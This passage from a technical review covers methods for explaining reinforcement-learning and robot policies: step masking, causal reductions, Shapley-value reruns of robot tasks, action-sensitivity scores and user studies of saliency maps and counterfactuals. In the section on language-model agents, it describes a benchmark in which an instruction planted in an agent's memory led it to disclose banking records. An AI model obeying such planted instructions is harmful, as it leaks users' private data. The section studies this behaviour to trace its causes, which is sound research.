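|---|---|---|---|---|
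| Pong | 84.9 | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (two simulated humanoids) | 35.9 | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 29.9 | 0.3 | 18.6 | 25.2 |
| StarCraft II | 83.0 | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 |

StateMask is clearly ahead in Pong, You-Shall-Not-Pass and DouDizhu. In Connect 4 and StarCraft II, its lead over the next best method is within the variation between repetitions. The comparison does not include randomly chosen steps, which might have done nearly as well in StarCraft II, where all four methods did similar damage.

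LazyMDP's results are direct evidence on whether a quantity measured at one step can predict the return. If its Q-values were exact and the agent always took the best action, the gap would equal the expected loss from one random action at that step. The gap can still predict the return poorly, because the Q-values are inexact or because several random actions together do more or less harm than the sum of their separate effects. Cheng and colleagues attribute the poor prediction to the estimates used by both value-based methods, because these estimates tend to be similar for neighbouring states.

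StateMask has a related weakness. If randomising the action at one step raises the return and randomising it at another lowers the return by the same amount, the mask can randomise both and mark neither as important. StateMask also shows only when the action mattered, not which input the policy relied on then.

### Using the important steps to retrain an agent

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the mask's training. It assumes that in every state a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. Masking then cannot raise the return, so *RICE* drops the absolute value and trains the mask to maximise the return plus a small bonus $\alpha$ for each randomised step. This reduced training time by 17% on average, with fidelity scores comparable to StateMask's.

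The assumption is questionable for an agent that has learned something harmful, since a random action may be better than the one the agent would choose. The *StateMask* paper found that maximising the return directly gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents. RICE is meant for agents that have stopped improving, and some of these may well do better in some states by acting at random.

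RICE uses the explanation to continue an agent's training. Some practice runs start from the most important step of a recorded run and others from the normal starting state, and the agent earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The researchers compared important steps with randomly chosen ones, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. The table gives the return for six of their eight tasks.

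| Task | Before retraining | Random steps | Steps chosen by StateMask | Steps chosen by RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,662 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,970 | 3,983 | 3,983 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,136 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.1 | −20.0 |
| Simulated driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 16.3 | 17.0 |

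For the three walking robots, restarting from random steps gave between 86% and 94% of RICE's improvement, probably because walking repeats the same few movements, so one step of a run is much like another. In driving, random steps gave only about a fifth of the improvement, and in network defence they made the agent worse. Knowing which steps matter is useful mainly when a run has a few decisive moments. RICE's experiments did not use gradients to choose steps, so it is unknown whether restarting from the steps with the largest policy Jacobian would help.

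### A small causal model of the return

Randomising an action shows whether it matters but not which way to change it. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a small random shift $\delta A_t$ to every action while the policy runs, then record the states, the actions and the return $Y$. From many such runs they fit a causal model with only two variables,

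$$Y=\alpha Z+\text{noise}.$$

They learn two functions along with the small model. The function $\tau$ condenses a run's states and actions into a single number $Z$, and $\omega$ converts shifts to the actions into a shift of $Z$. Training makes the small model agree with the simulator, so shifting $Z$ by $\omega$ in the small model should give the same distribution as shifting the actions, running the simulator and then computing $Z$ and $Y$. To keep the result readable, both functions are sums of separate contributions from each variable at each time step, which a researcher can plot as heat maps.

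If the two agree, the shifts change the expected return by $\alpha\,\omega(\delta A)$. For small shifts, this estimates the average effect, over many runs, of changing an action on the return when the policy responds normally afterwards. A gradient explanation of the action leaves out this factor. Estimating it does not require a differentiable simulator, and the average can be informative even if single runs are chaotic.

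Kekić and colleagues applied the method to two policies that swing a pendulum upright. For one policy, the heat maps suggested that it did better swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical, and the average rewards confirmed this. For the other, $\omega$ indicated that more negative torque near the end of a run would raise the return. The recorded runs showed that this was because the pendulum often tipped over in the positive direction, and the policy then had to swing it through a full circle. The researchers did not report correcting the torque to see whether the return rose, which would have been the most direct check.

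They also studied a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. Swinging back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived was associated with high rewards, and swinging forward too early with low rewards. Balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced near the net were harder to return, and the positions of 400 missed balls fitted this pattern. The experiment shifted only the actions, so the findings about the arm's position during a run are weaker evidence of causation than those about torque, because the position depends on the ball and on earlier actions, which also affect the reward in other ways.

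Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact solution is unique, apart from rescaling, if the shifts and noise add to the variables and some technical conditions hold. Their proof that a solution exists covers only a narrower class of systems. A single cause with a linear effect on the return may be too simple a description of a task that a policy can fail in several unrelated ways.

### Causes in the records of language-model agents

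A language-model agent reads a user's request, calls tools such as an email program or a file system, reads the results and decides what to do next. Everything it has read and written so far is part of its input, so an early message can affect an action many steps later. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for tracing such effects, with 1,351 recorded runs that each have one action to explain. The agent carried out its task in 409 runs, did something unsafe in 532, and refused an unsafe request in 410.

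The benchmark divides each run into components, such as a message or a tool call with its result, and labels one component as the main cause of a later action. In one run, an instruction stored in the agent's memory led it to disclose banking records several tool calls later. The distance from cause to action averaged 2.4 to 3.9 components, depending on the type of action and the source of the run, and the longest was 23.

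Chen and colleagues tested two gradient-free methods. *Incremental attribution* reveals the run one component at a time and records how much each addition raises the log-probability of the action. *Leave-one-out attribution* is a perturbation method that deletes one component from the complete record and measures how much the log-probability falls. The table gives the share of runs in which each method ranked the labelled cause first. The last two rows combine the published figures.

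| Action explained | Position of the cause | Runs | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task carried out | directly before | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| Task carried out | further back | 292 | 47% | 12% |
| Unsafe action | directly before | 189 | 41% | 85% |
| Unsafe action | further back | 342 | 30% | 37% |
| Refusal | directly before | 205 | 18% | 95% |
| Refusal | further back | 204 | 13% | 45% |
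| All | directly before | 511 | 45% | 92% |
| All | further back | 838 | 32% | 30% |

Across all runs, incremental attribution found the cause 37% of the time and leave-one-out 54%. A rule that always picked the component directly before the action would have scored 38%, slightly better than incremental attribution. The perfect scores in the top row mean little, because those runs had only two components to choose from.

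Leave-one-out attribution probably does badly on distant causes because it leaves the rest of the record unchanged. If a planted instruction makes an agent open a file, and the contents lead it to send an email, deleting the instruction still leaves the opened file in the record. The email remains likely, so the instruction gets little credit. This fits the results for the unsafe runs with longer chains of causes. With three guesses per run, leave-one-out found on average 77% of the steps through which the agent carried out the unsafe action, but only 23% of the earlier steps through which the harmful influence spread.

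A language model helped produce and check the labels, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations. A high score therefore means agreement with a judgement about the cause. Nobody verified that judgement by removing the component and rerunning the agent from that point. Rerunning would also let the later tool calls change, so it would measure the influence that leave-one-out attribution misses.

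## Robot manipulation: immediate action change against task success

Researchers can restart a simulated robot from the same position, replace one of its inputs and see whether it still completes its task. This lets them rank a policy's inputs by their effect on the next action or on the outcome, and test which ranking better identifies the inputs the task depends on. Kim and Park (2026) ran this comparison on 30 tasks in *IMPACT-VLA*.

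### Vision-language-action models

The policies in these experiments are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). Developers start with a network trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. A VLA receives camera images, a written instruction and usually *proprioception*, sensor readings of the arm's position. Many VLAs return several actions at once. OpenVLA-OFT, which Kim and Park studied, returned eight, and the robot carried out all eight before the model received new images.

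*Let It Be Simple* (2026) shows that comparing single actions can make an important input seem almost unnecessary. A policy without proprioception matched recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy, with position errors 0.93 to 1.03 times as large. The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks whose fixed scenes let the policy estimate the arm's position from the images. But when the policy controlled the arm itself, it often failed to grasp, and it completed only 18.2% of runs in one group of tasks. The researchers then restarted the simulator from its failed runs, either just before the grasp or at the grasp. The full policy completed 94.4% and 91.7% of these runs, and the policy without proprioception completed 5.6%.

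### How IMPACT-VLA reruns a task

Kim and Park used three groups of ten LIBERO tasks, called Spatial, Object and Goal. For each task, they recorded one successful run and divided it into phases at points where the robot's movement changed. For each part $j$ of the action, such as the gripper command, they compared its average before and after a possible dividing point $c$:

$$C_j(c)=\sqrt{\frac{n_L n_R}{n_L+n_R}}\;\big|\bar a_{j,\text{before}}-\bar a_{j,\text{after}}\big| ,$$

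where $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of steps on each side. They first divided each part of the action by its standard deviation, and kept the strongest dividing point if $C_j$ exceeded 5. They then moved each one to the nearest step at which the policy received new inputs. The runs had three to six phases, usually four or five.

A *block* is one input during one phase, for example the wrist camera during the second phase. There were four inputs (the wrist camera, a camera facing the scene, proprioception and the instruction), which gave each task 12 to 24 blocks. To remove a block, the researchers replaced that input throughout its phase with an average image, an average arm state or an empty instruction. All other inputs came from the simulator's current state, so if replacing an image made the arm drift, later images showed the arm in its new position.

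Let $V(S)$ be the probability that the robot completes the task when only the blocks in $S$ are intact. Kim and Park estimated each block's Shapley value with $V$ as the value function. Because 24 blocks have about 16.8 million subsets, they sampled 128 random orders of the blocks. For each order, they began with every block replaced, restored the blocks one at a time and reran the task after each change.

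In a small artificial problem with known answers, using 128 orders gave average errors below 0.03, which is accurate enough to identify the most important blocks. But 24 blocks share at most one unit of success, an average of about 0.04 each, so the ranking of the less important ones is uncertain.

Early in the Spatial and Object tasks, the wrist camera mattered most. Later, proprioception became more important in Spatial and the scene camera in Object. In the Goal tasks, the instruction mattered early. This is plausible because, according to *Let It Be Simple*, these tasks share a scene and differ only in their instructions. The most important input changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks, although sampling error alone would produce some changes.

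### The direct comparison

Kim and Park tested five rankings by deletion, which replaces the top one to five blocks, and by insertion, which keeps only those blocks. After each change, they reran the task from the same start. The deletion score measures lost success, so higher is better, unlike in the usual test for classifiers. The insertion score measures how much success the kept blocks restore.

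The one-step method replaces a block's input and measures the immediate change in the action. Leave-one-out replaces one block at a time and reruns the whole task. The within-phase method calculates Shapley values for the inputs in one phase, leaving the other phases intact. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Ranking | Reruns the task | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over all blocks | yes | 0.810 (0.746–0.861) | 0.104 (0.050–0.163) |
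| Shapley values within phases | yes | 0.796 (0.743–0.846) | 0.082 (0.035–0.144) |
| Leave-one-out | yes | 0.780 (0.697–0.851) | 0.017 (0.002–0.035) |
| One-step action change | no | 0.670 (0.548–0.777) | 0.030 (0.002–0.062) |
| Random | no | 0.278 (0.228–0.325) | 0.005 (0.001–0.009) |

The full Shapley ranking beat the one-step ranking on both the deletion and insertion tests. Their deletion intervals overlap slightly, but the methods ran on the same tasks, and the interval for the task-by-task difference excluded zero on both tests. The one-step ranking still achieved about three quarters of the full method's improvement over a random ranking on deletion, but only about a quarter on insertion.

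The method's advantage over simpler methods that also rerun the task is less clear. Kim and Park found no clear difference between it and within-phase Shapley values on either test, or between it and leave-one-out on deletion. The main benefit for finding the blocks a robot needs therefore seems to come from rerunning the task, not from averaging over subsets.

Leave-one-out did worse on insertion, probably because it gives no credit to inputs that can substitute for each other. Occlusion had the same problem in the saturated steering example. All the insertion scores are low because a robot with at most five of its blocks rarely completes the task, so the scores are useful only for comparing the methods.

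### How far the comparison reaches

The test closely resembles the winning Shapley method, since both replace inputs with averages, rerun the task and record success. Huber and colleagues found with Atari agents that a saliency map scores well when the test alters the image in the same way as the method that produced the map. The similarity matters less here, because task success is what the explanation is supposed to predict and the one-step method used the same blocks. But it does make the result partly a check that the Shapley estimates are accurate.

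A stricter test would rank the blocks with one kind of replacement and score the ranking with another. Kim and Park also calculated Shapley values with grey images, blur and noise in place of the average image. The rankings from different replacements had correlations between 0.73 and 0.82, and their top three blocks overlapped by 86% to 93%. The advantage might therefore hold with a different replacement, but all the published deletion and insertion scores use the average image.

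The one-step method replaces a whole image or instruction, so it is not a gradient. The comparison is good evidence that the immediate change in the action is a worse guide to success than rerunning the task, but a gradient could do better or worse than the one-step method. It would also be hard to rank blocks by plain gradients, because pixels, joint positions and words have no common scale.

All the results come from one policy in one simulator, with one starting state and one successful reference run per task. They do not show how well the method would explain a failure.

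### Completing the task by another route

The reruns also show how inputs in different phases depend on each other. For an earlier block $i$ and a later block $j$, Kim and Park averaged

$$V(S\cup\{i,j\})-V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S\cup\{j\})+V(S)$$

over random sets $S$ of other blocks. A positive value means that the blocks are worth more together than separately. The strongest positive case was the wrist camera followed by proprioception. A negative value suggests that one block can partly replace the other, and about 31% of pairs had one.

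In the negative pairs, replacing the earlier block raised the later block's average contribution from 0.025 to 0.082. This 3.3-fold increase, which the paper presents as a main finding, largely follows from how the researchers selected the pairs, because the interaction is negative precisely when the later block contributes more without the earlier one. Repeating the measurement on selected pairs with new sets $S$ gives better evidence. The average interaction was −0.066 for 38 negative pairs (interval −0.106 to −0.029), +0.182 for 52 positive pairs (0.136 to 0.226) and close to zero for 60 control pairs.

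The researchers then looked at cases where losing the earlier input had moved the gripper off its original path. They counted a *behavioural recovery* when the later input helped bring the gripper back towards that path, and a *functional recovery* when the later input raised the success rate, and by more than it would have with the earlier input intact.

| Type of pair | Behavioural recovery | Functional recovery | Both |
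|---|---|---|---|
| Positive interaction | 20.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Negative interaction | 22.9% | 81.3% | 18.8% |
| Control | 50.0% | 18.8% | 6.3% |

In 62.5% of the negative pairs, the later input helped the robot succeed without returning the gripper to its original path. In the control pairs, the gripper often moved back towards its path without helping the robot succeed. Kim and Park acknowledge that the rate of functional recovery in the negative pairs is high partly because of how the pairs were chosen. They also compared gripper positions at the same moment in each run, so a robot that followed the original path a second late would appear to have left it. This could account for some of the 62.5%.

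An explanation of a run can therefore be faithful to the arm's path but not to the task's success, or the reverse. For example, if removing an early image sends the arm along another route to the same cup, the image matters a great deal to the path but little to success.

### The cost of rerunning

Each random order requires one run with every block replaced, then one more each time a block is restored. With 128 orders, a task with 24 blocks needs $128\times25=3{,}200$ runs. Five of the 30 tasks had that many blocks. Across all 30, the method needs 77,568 runs for one kind of replacement and about 310,000 for all four.

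The longest runs had a limit of 300 steps, or 38 calls to the policy, so computing Shapley values for one task could take more than 120,000 calls. Computing the gradient of a single number summarising the action would take at most 38 forward and backward passes for the same run. Leave-one-out with 24 blocks compares 25 conditions, so repeating each 16 times would take 400 runs, an eighth as many as the Shapley values need.

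Simulations can run in parallel, but a physical robot has to make its attempts one at a time. At half a minute each, 3,200 attempts would take almost 27 hours, not counting the time to put the objects back in place. Small differences in how someone places them would also add noise to every comparison. Rerunning is therefore mainly practical in simulation, or for testing a few specific claims on a real robot.

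### A one-step score that tracks success

In *Embodied Interpretability*, presented at the ICML conference, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give evidence in favour of one-step measures. Their *Interventional Significance Score* (ISS) blurs random parts of the camera images and measures how far the predicted action moves. The score for location $i$ is

$$\mathrm{ISS}_i=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(1-m_i^{(k)}\big)\,\big\|\pi(\tilde x^{(k)})-\pi(x)\big\|^2 ,$$

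where $x$ is the original input and $\tilde x^{(k)}$ the version blurred by mask $k$. The value $m_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if the location stays clear and 0 if it is blurred, and $p$ is the probability that it stays clear. The score is thus the average change in the action over masks that hide that location. It is close to RISE, with the action in place of a class probability. The researchers used recorded frames and did not let the altered actions affect later ones, so the score is purely action-level.

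The experiment used a vision-language-action model (VLA) called π0.5, trained on 18 simulated tasks and tested on those and 23 new ones. The simulator labelled which parts of each image showed the robot, relevant objects or irrelevant things such as the background and distractors. The *nuisance mass ratio* is the share of the highest-scoring $k$% of locations that lay on irrelevant things. Tasks with a higher ratio had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.77 at $k=10$. The ratio, a measurement of immediate actions, therefore accounted for about 59% of the variation in success.

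Zhang and colleagues tried cutoffs of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20% and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. This probably exaggerates the correlation a little, but they describe those at 1% and 20% as only slightly weaker. Their plot has 205 points, one for each task and random seed, but success on most tasks changed little from seed to seed, so the effective sample is smaller than 205. With 41 independent tasks, a correlation of −0.77 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.87 to −0.61.

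A more serious problem is that other differences between the tasks could explain the correlation. The policy succeeded in 59% of runs on the training tasks and 24% on the new ones. An unfamiliar scene could make the policy respond more to the background and also make the task harder, without the first causing the second. Small objects could have a similar effect, since they are hard to grasp and leave more of the image as background. It would help to check the correlation within the training tasks alone, and to rerun the tasks that had high and low ratios with a changed background.

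This result is compatible with Kim and Park's, in which the one-step ranking also did much better than chance. A one-step score can help identify tasks on which a policy is likely to fail but still be a poor guide to which input, and at which moment, determines the outcome of a particular run.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the ISS with attention and with the size of each image token's internal vector (its *norm*), neither of which needs extra runs of the network. They altered the irrelevant regions in 1,000 episodes by changing texture, changing shape, or covering patches, and measured whether the map changed more when the action changed more. Across the three alterations, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 for the ISS, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention, and 0.33 to 0.47 for token norms.

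The test favored the ISS because both were based on changes in the action. The test's patches also used the same kind of random mask and blur as the ISS. The attention scores came from the part of the network that processes images before they are combined with the instruction, so they could not reflect what the robot had to do. A map could also change at the right times while marking the wrong places. The comparison did not include gradients.

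With 100 masks, one ISS map took 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long as one ordinary prediction (0.079 seconds). Zhang and colleagues suggest that a score based on the policy Jacobian could replace the masks and need only a single pass, but they leave this to future work.

In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more direct link between a one-step measurement and success. They covered the target object and measured the relative change in the internal representation from which π0.5 produces its actions. The effect of covering the object faded in the later layers. Changing how those layers combine information, without retraining, strengthened the effect and raised average success across five task groups from 48.2% to 50.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from one group, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. Success fell slightly in three of the other four, so a stronger response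 to the object did not reliably indicate better performance.

### Interventions and integrated gradients on the same models

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) applied the ISS and integrated gradients to four models that follow written directions through buildings. For 200 decisions, the researchers marked the image regions they considered important. The table gives the share of each map's highest-scoring pixels that fell inside those regions, with the ISS first and integrated gradients second.

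| Model | Top 1% | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66, 0.52 | 0.52, 0.46 | 0.41, 0.40 | 0.36, 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60, 0.46 | 0.55, 0.43 | 0.44, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.38 |
| DualVLN | 0.55, 0.42 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.43, 0.41 | 0.39, 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.37, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.37 |

For three of the models, the ISS did clearly better than integrated gradients at the top 1%. For NaVILA, the two methods were nearly equal there, and integrated gradients did slightly better at the other cutoffs. The methods gave similar scores for every model at the top 50%, partly because scores must converge as the cutoff approaches 100%, where every map's score equals the marked share of the image. Two maps can also have equal scores while highlighting different pixels.

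Makowski and colleagues suggest that gradients weaken as they pass back through such large networks, which would make the maps diffuse. But the two methods also explain different outputs. Integrated gradients explained the probability of the model's output text, while the ISS measured how far the resulting movement changed. The test measures agreement with people and not faithfulness. (The same applies to an earlier study of a simulated robot arm, *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which judged occlusion maps better than integrated gradients by eye.)

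The navigation study also tested the models over whole runs. They keep earlier images as memory, and the researchers blurred a growing share of these images, starting with the oldest.

| Model | Success with intact memory | Half blurred | 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.8% |
| DualVLN | 48.5% | 44.0% | 21.6% |
| AwareVLN | 58.2% | 49.3% | 15.7% |
| NaVILA | 50.0% | 48.5% | 14.2% |

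CorrectNav's immediate actions responded strongly to blurred memories, yet it kept the largest share of its success. AwareVLN's actions responded less, but it lost the largest share. Makowski and colleagues conclude that sensitivity and success have no apparent correlation, and that a model's ability to recover through its other inputs matters more. Four models are too few to rule out a correlation, and the ISS values are hard to compare because some models predict more steps at a time than others. The results still include clear examples of a strong immediate response with a modest effect on success, and the reverse. This part of the study did not use integrated gradients to choose which images to blur.

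### Gradients and reruns in the same study

No published study appears to have ranked a manipulation policy's inputs by their gradients, removed the highest-ranked ones and rerun the task to score the ranking. *See like a Robot* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Its policy receives ordinary images and a *pointmap*, which gives each pixel's three-dimensional position relative to the gripper. The gradient of the policy's predicted movement over the next 25 steps was concentrated on the target object for the pointmap and spread more widely for the ordinary image.

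They then hid the pointmap positions of the target and the robot throughout runs of eight pick-and-place tasks. The success rate fell from 52.9% to 42.1%. Hiding an area of the same shape elsewhere left it at 51.5%, and hiding the same number of scattered pixels left it at 52.5%. These results are good evidence that the policy uses the target and robot positions to complete the tasks, and they also support the general reading of the gradient maps.

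However, Lee and colleagues chose what to hide by object, not by gradient. The mask covered both the robot and the target, so masking the robot's positions may account for some or all of the fall. They also did not test whether the target's large-gradient pixels matter more than its small-gradient ones. *VLA-Trace* (2026) likewise chooses regions by what they show, and measures several VLAs' task success after hiding the target, gripper, robot body or background.

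Research on making VLAs faster already includes most of the missing experiment. *FastVLA* (2026) ranked image tokens by three kinds of attention, removed more and more of them, and measured how often OpenVLA-OFT still completed LIBERO tasks. *POKE* (2026) selects tokens by probing how sensitive the action is to them, although the probe may use a finite change rather than a derivative.

A gradient ranking could also be added to Kim and Park's comparison as a sixth method. Integrated gradients with the average image and arm state as baselines would put those inputs on the same scale, and the instruction would need its own baseline. If each of the five cutoffs took 16 runs per task, testing the new ranking would take 2,400 runs for deletion and another 2,400 for insertion. That is about 6% of the number needed to calculate the Shapley values.

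## User studies: saliency maps and counterfactual explanations

Even an accurate explanation can lead people to the wrong conclusion, as *Exploratory Not Explanatory* warned about saliency maps. In user studies, researchers show participants explanations of an agent, then measure how well the participants predict its actions, choose between agents, find a flaw or correct a failure.

### Predicting an agent from saliency maps

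In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) tested object saliency maps on 40 people. These maps are made by hiding one object at a time. Participants watched clips of a Ms. Pac-Man agent, each ending just before an important move. Half then saw the last three screenshots, and the other half saw three saliency maps instead. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

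The results differed widely between situations, which the averages do not show. In one of the ten tests, 75% of the screenshot group wrongly expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards some pellets. In another test, the screenshot group did better. The maps did not show the walls or what each object was, and the screenshots did not show saliency. A third group given both would have shown whether the maps add anything to the screenshots.

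In the study by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, everyone saw the ordinary picture. The 124 participants, none with any training in AI, watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas at each turn. One group saw only the game. The others also saw saliency maps, "reward bars" or both. The researchers made these maps by altering a property of an object, such as its health or whether it was a friend, and measuring the change in predicted reward. The bars divided the agent's Q-value into six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts:

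$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group shown both saliency maps and reward bars scored higher than the group shown neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars improved the scores overall (p = 0.012), but the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The two explanations also drew attention to different aspects of the agent's behavior. All eight people who noticed that the agent put too much weight on avoiding hits to its own side had seen the bars. Ten of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death had seen the maps.

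The explanations helped people describe the agent but not predict its choices. Predictions did not improve over the session in any group, and when the agent made a surprising choice, no group did better than guessing. At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. People with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

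Anderson and colleagues set a harder test than Iyer and colleagues, because Anderson's participants had to apply what they had learned from earlier turns. Iyer and colleagues showed people maps of the situation they were being asked about. Such a map can serve as a hint, as it did in Puri and colleagues' chess puzzles.

No participant in either study, or in the earlier Breakout study, saw a gradient map. Iyer and colleagues printed one next to their object map and judged it less intelligible, but did not test it on users. These results do not show whether a gradient map would help people predict a policy.

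### How researchers make counterfactuals

If an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, a *counterfactual state* $s'$ is a similar state in which it would take a different action $a'$. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, generate such states as game frames. An encoder compresses a frame into 16 numbers, and a generator rebuilds the frame from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. A third network is trained to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, and the encoder is trained to make this prediction fail. The 16 numbers then mainly describe parts of the frame that don't affect the agent's choice. The generator has to get the rest from the action probabilities, so changing these probabilities changes the frame.

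Simply setting the probability of $a'$ to 1 could produce an unrealistic picture. Olson and colleagues instead look for a nearby internal state of the agent in which $a'$ is more likely. If $w_0$ is a compressed version of the agent's current internal state, they use gradient descent to find the $w$ that minimises

$$\|w-w_0\|^2+\log\big(1-\pi(w,a')\big),$$

where $\pi(w,a')$ is the probability of $a'$ in internal state $w$. The first term keeps $w$ close to the current state, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more likely. The generator then draws the frame using the new probabilities. The policy's gradients therefore help to produce this explanation, although the user sees only a picture.

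Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, point out that nothing in this procedure directly trains the generator to draw a frame that makes the agent choose $a'$. Their own method sorts recorded frames by the action the agent chose, then trains a generator $G$ to translate frames from one group to another. It penalises frames that do not look like the real game and frames that a classifier does not associate with the target action. A further penalty,

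$$\|s-G(G(s,a'),a)\|_1,$$

requires that translating the frame back recovers the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. This method needs only the agent's frames and actions.

A generated frame may show a situation that the agent could never reach. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) therefore search through possible futures from the current state for one in which the agent would take $a'$. The search minimises

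$$L=\alpha\,n+\beta\Big(1-\prod_t p(a_t)\Big)+\gamma\big(1-P[\text{agent takes } a']\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of actions needed to reach the new state, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $p(a_t)$ is a softmax of the agent's Q-values, which measures how likely it is to take each of those actions. The last term allows for chance events along the way. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the three terms.

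All three methods explain a single choice by showing another state in which the agent would choose differently. Like a gradient, they explain only one step. A counterfactual can show the effect of a larger change, such as the lane-keeping car's swerve at half a metre, which the zero gradient at 0.49 m doesn't reveal. But it doesn't show how the new action would affect the rest of the run. Olson and colleagues leave these long-term effects to future work. RACCER's search covers several steps, but only to make sure that the agent can reach the new state.

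*ACTER*, by Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), takes a failure, such as a car crash, and looks for changes to the last few actions that would have avoided it. It reruns each candidate sequence in the simulator with the same random events as the original run. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the sequences that avoid the failure. It favours those that make few, small and recent changes and still work when the random events vary. The researchers tested it on 247 crashes in simulated motorway driving, searching the last five actions before each. ACTER found an alternative for 89% of the crashes, changing 1.5 of the five actions on average. When the traffic behaved differently, these alternatives still avoided a crash about 85% of the time.

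ACTER's explanations are claims about a run that can be checked by re-execution. However, they describe the environment more than the policy, because the replacement actions come from the search rather than from the policy. For example, "The car would have avoided the crash by slowing down two steps earlier" may be true of any driver in the same position, and it does not explain why this policy kept its speed.

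### Finding a flaw and recognising a strategy

Olson and colleagues tested whether their generated counterfactual frames helped people identify a faulty agent. They trained two Space Invaders agents that achieved almost equal scores, but hid the area containing the player's ship from one of them. Participants watched a video of each agent and chose the one they thought was faulty. They then studied ten counterfactuals for each agent, with the changes highlighted, and answered again. A second group of 30 saw recorded frames instead of generated ones. From the frames where the agent had taken a different action, the researchers chose the one most similar to the original in the agent's internal representation.

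| Counterfactuals shown | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% |
| Most similar recorded frames | 63% | 47% |

Before seeing the generated frames, nobody in the first group correctly identified what the faulty agent could not see. Afterwards, 60% did. The ship never moved in the faulty agent's counterfactuals, which was a useful clue. The second group's decline may be due to chance (p = 0.14), but it makes it unlikely that the first group improved just by answering twice. (One passage of the paper says that the recorded frames also helped significantly, which contradicts its own table.)

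The researchers used a special setting for the faulty agent to make the changes in its frames easier to see. This could have made the two agents' pictures look different for reasons unrelated to the flaw. A flaw that makes an object invisible to the agent is also fairly easy to reveal, because people only have to notice what never changes.

Huber and colleagues gave participants a harder task, using three Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards. One mainly pursued blue ghosts, another pursued power pills, and the third avoided ghosts to stay alive. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned one point per agent for choosing the right object and no wrong one.

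| Explanation | Participants | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.80 |
| Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL scored significantly higher than both no explanation (p = 0.001) and the older method (p = 0.038). The older method also scored higher than no explanation, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

They compare this result with a 2021 study of saliency maps, also led by Tobias Huber, in which participants achieved 37% of the maximum score on a similar task. They report 50% for their own counterfactuals, although 1.65 out of 3 is 55%. The comparison is weak with either figure because the two studies had different participants and may have differed in difficulty. The lower score for saliency maps therefore does not necessarily mean that they are worse explanations.

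Comparing each explanation with its own control group is more informative. In the 2021 study, saliency maps helped participants no more than selected moments shown without maps. In the 2023 study, participants who saw GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals scored 55%, compared with 27% for the control group. This difference is better evidence for counterfactuals than the gap between 37% and 50%, but a direct test would have to use both explanations on the same agents and assign participants at random.

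### From actions to outcomes

People shown RACCER's counterfactuals predicted agents' actions somewhat better than people shown GANterfactual-RL's. In a small grid world, an agent had to shoot a dragon and could cut through trees or walls that blocked its way. Participants studied ten states for each of two agents, with two counterfactuals per state, then predicted each agent's actions in ten new states without explanations. The 63 people in the RACCER group got 76.2% right, compared with 70.9% for the 58 in the GANterfactual-RL group (p = 0.0185). Every participant saw explanations, so the study can't show whether either method helped. GANterfactual-RL was designed for images, which may also have put it at a disadvantage in a grid world.

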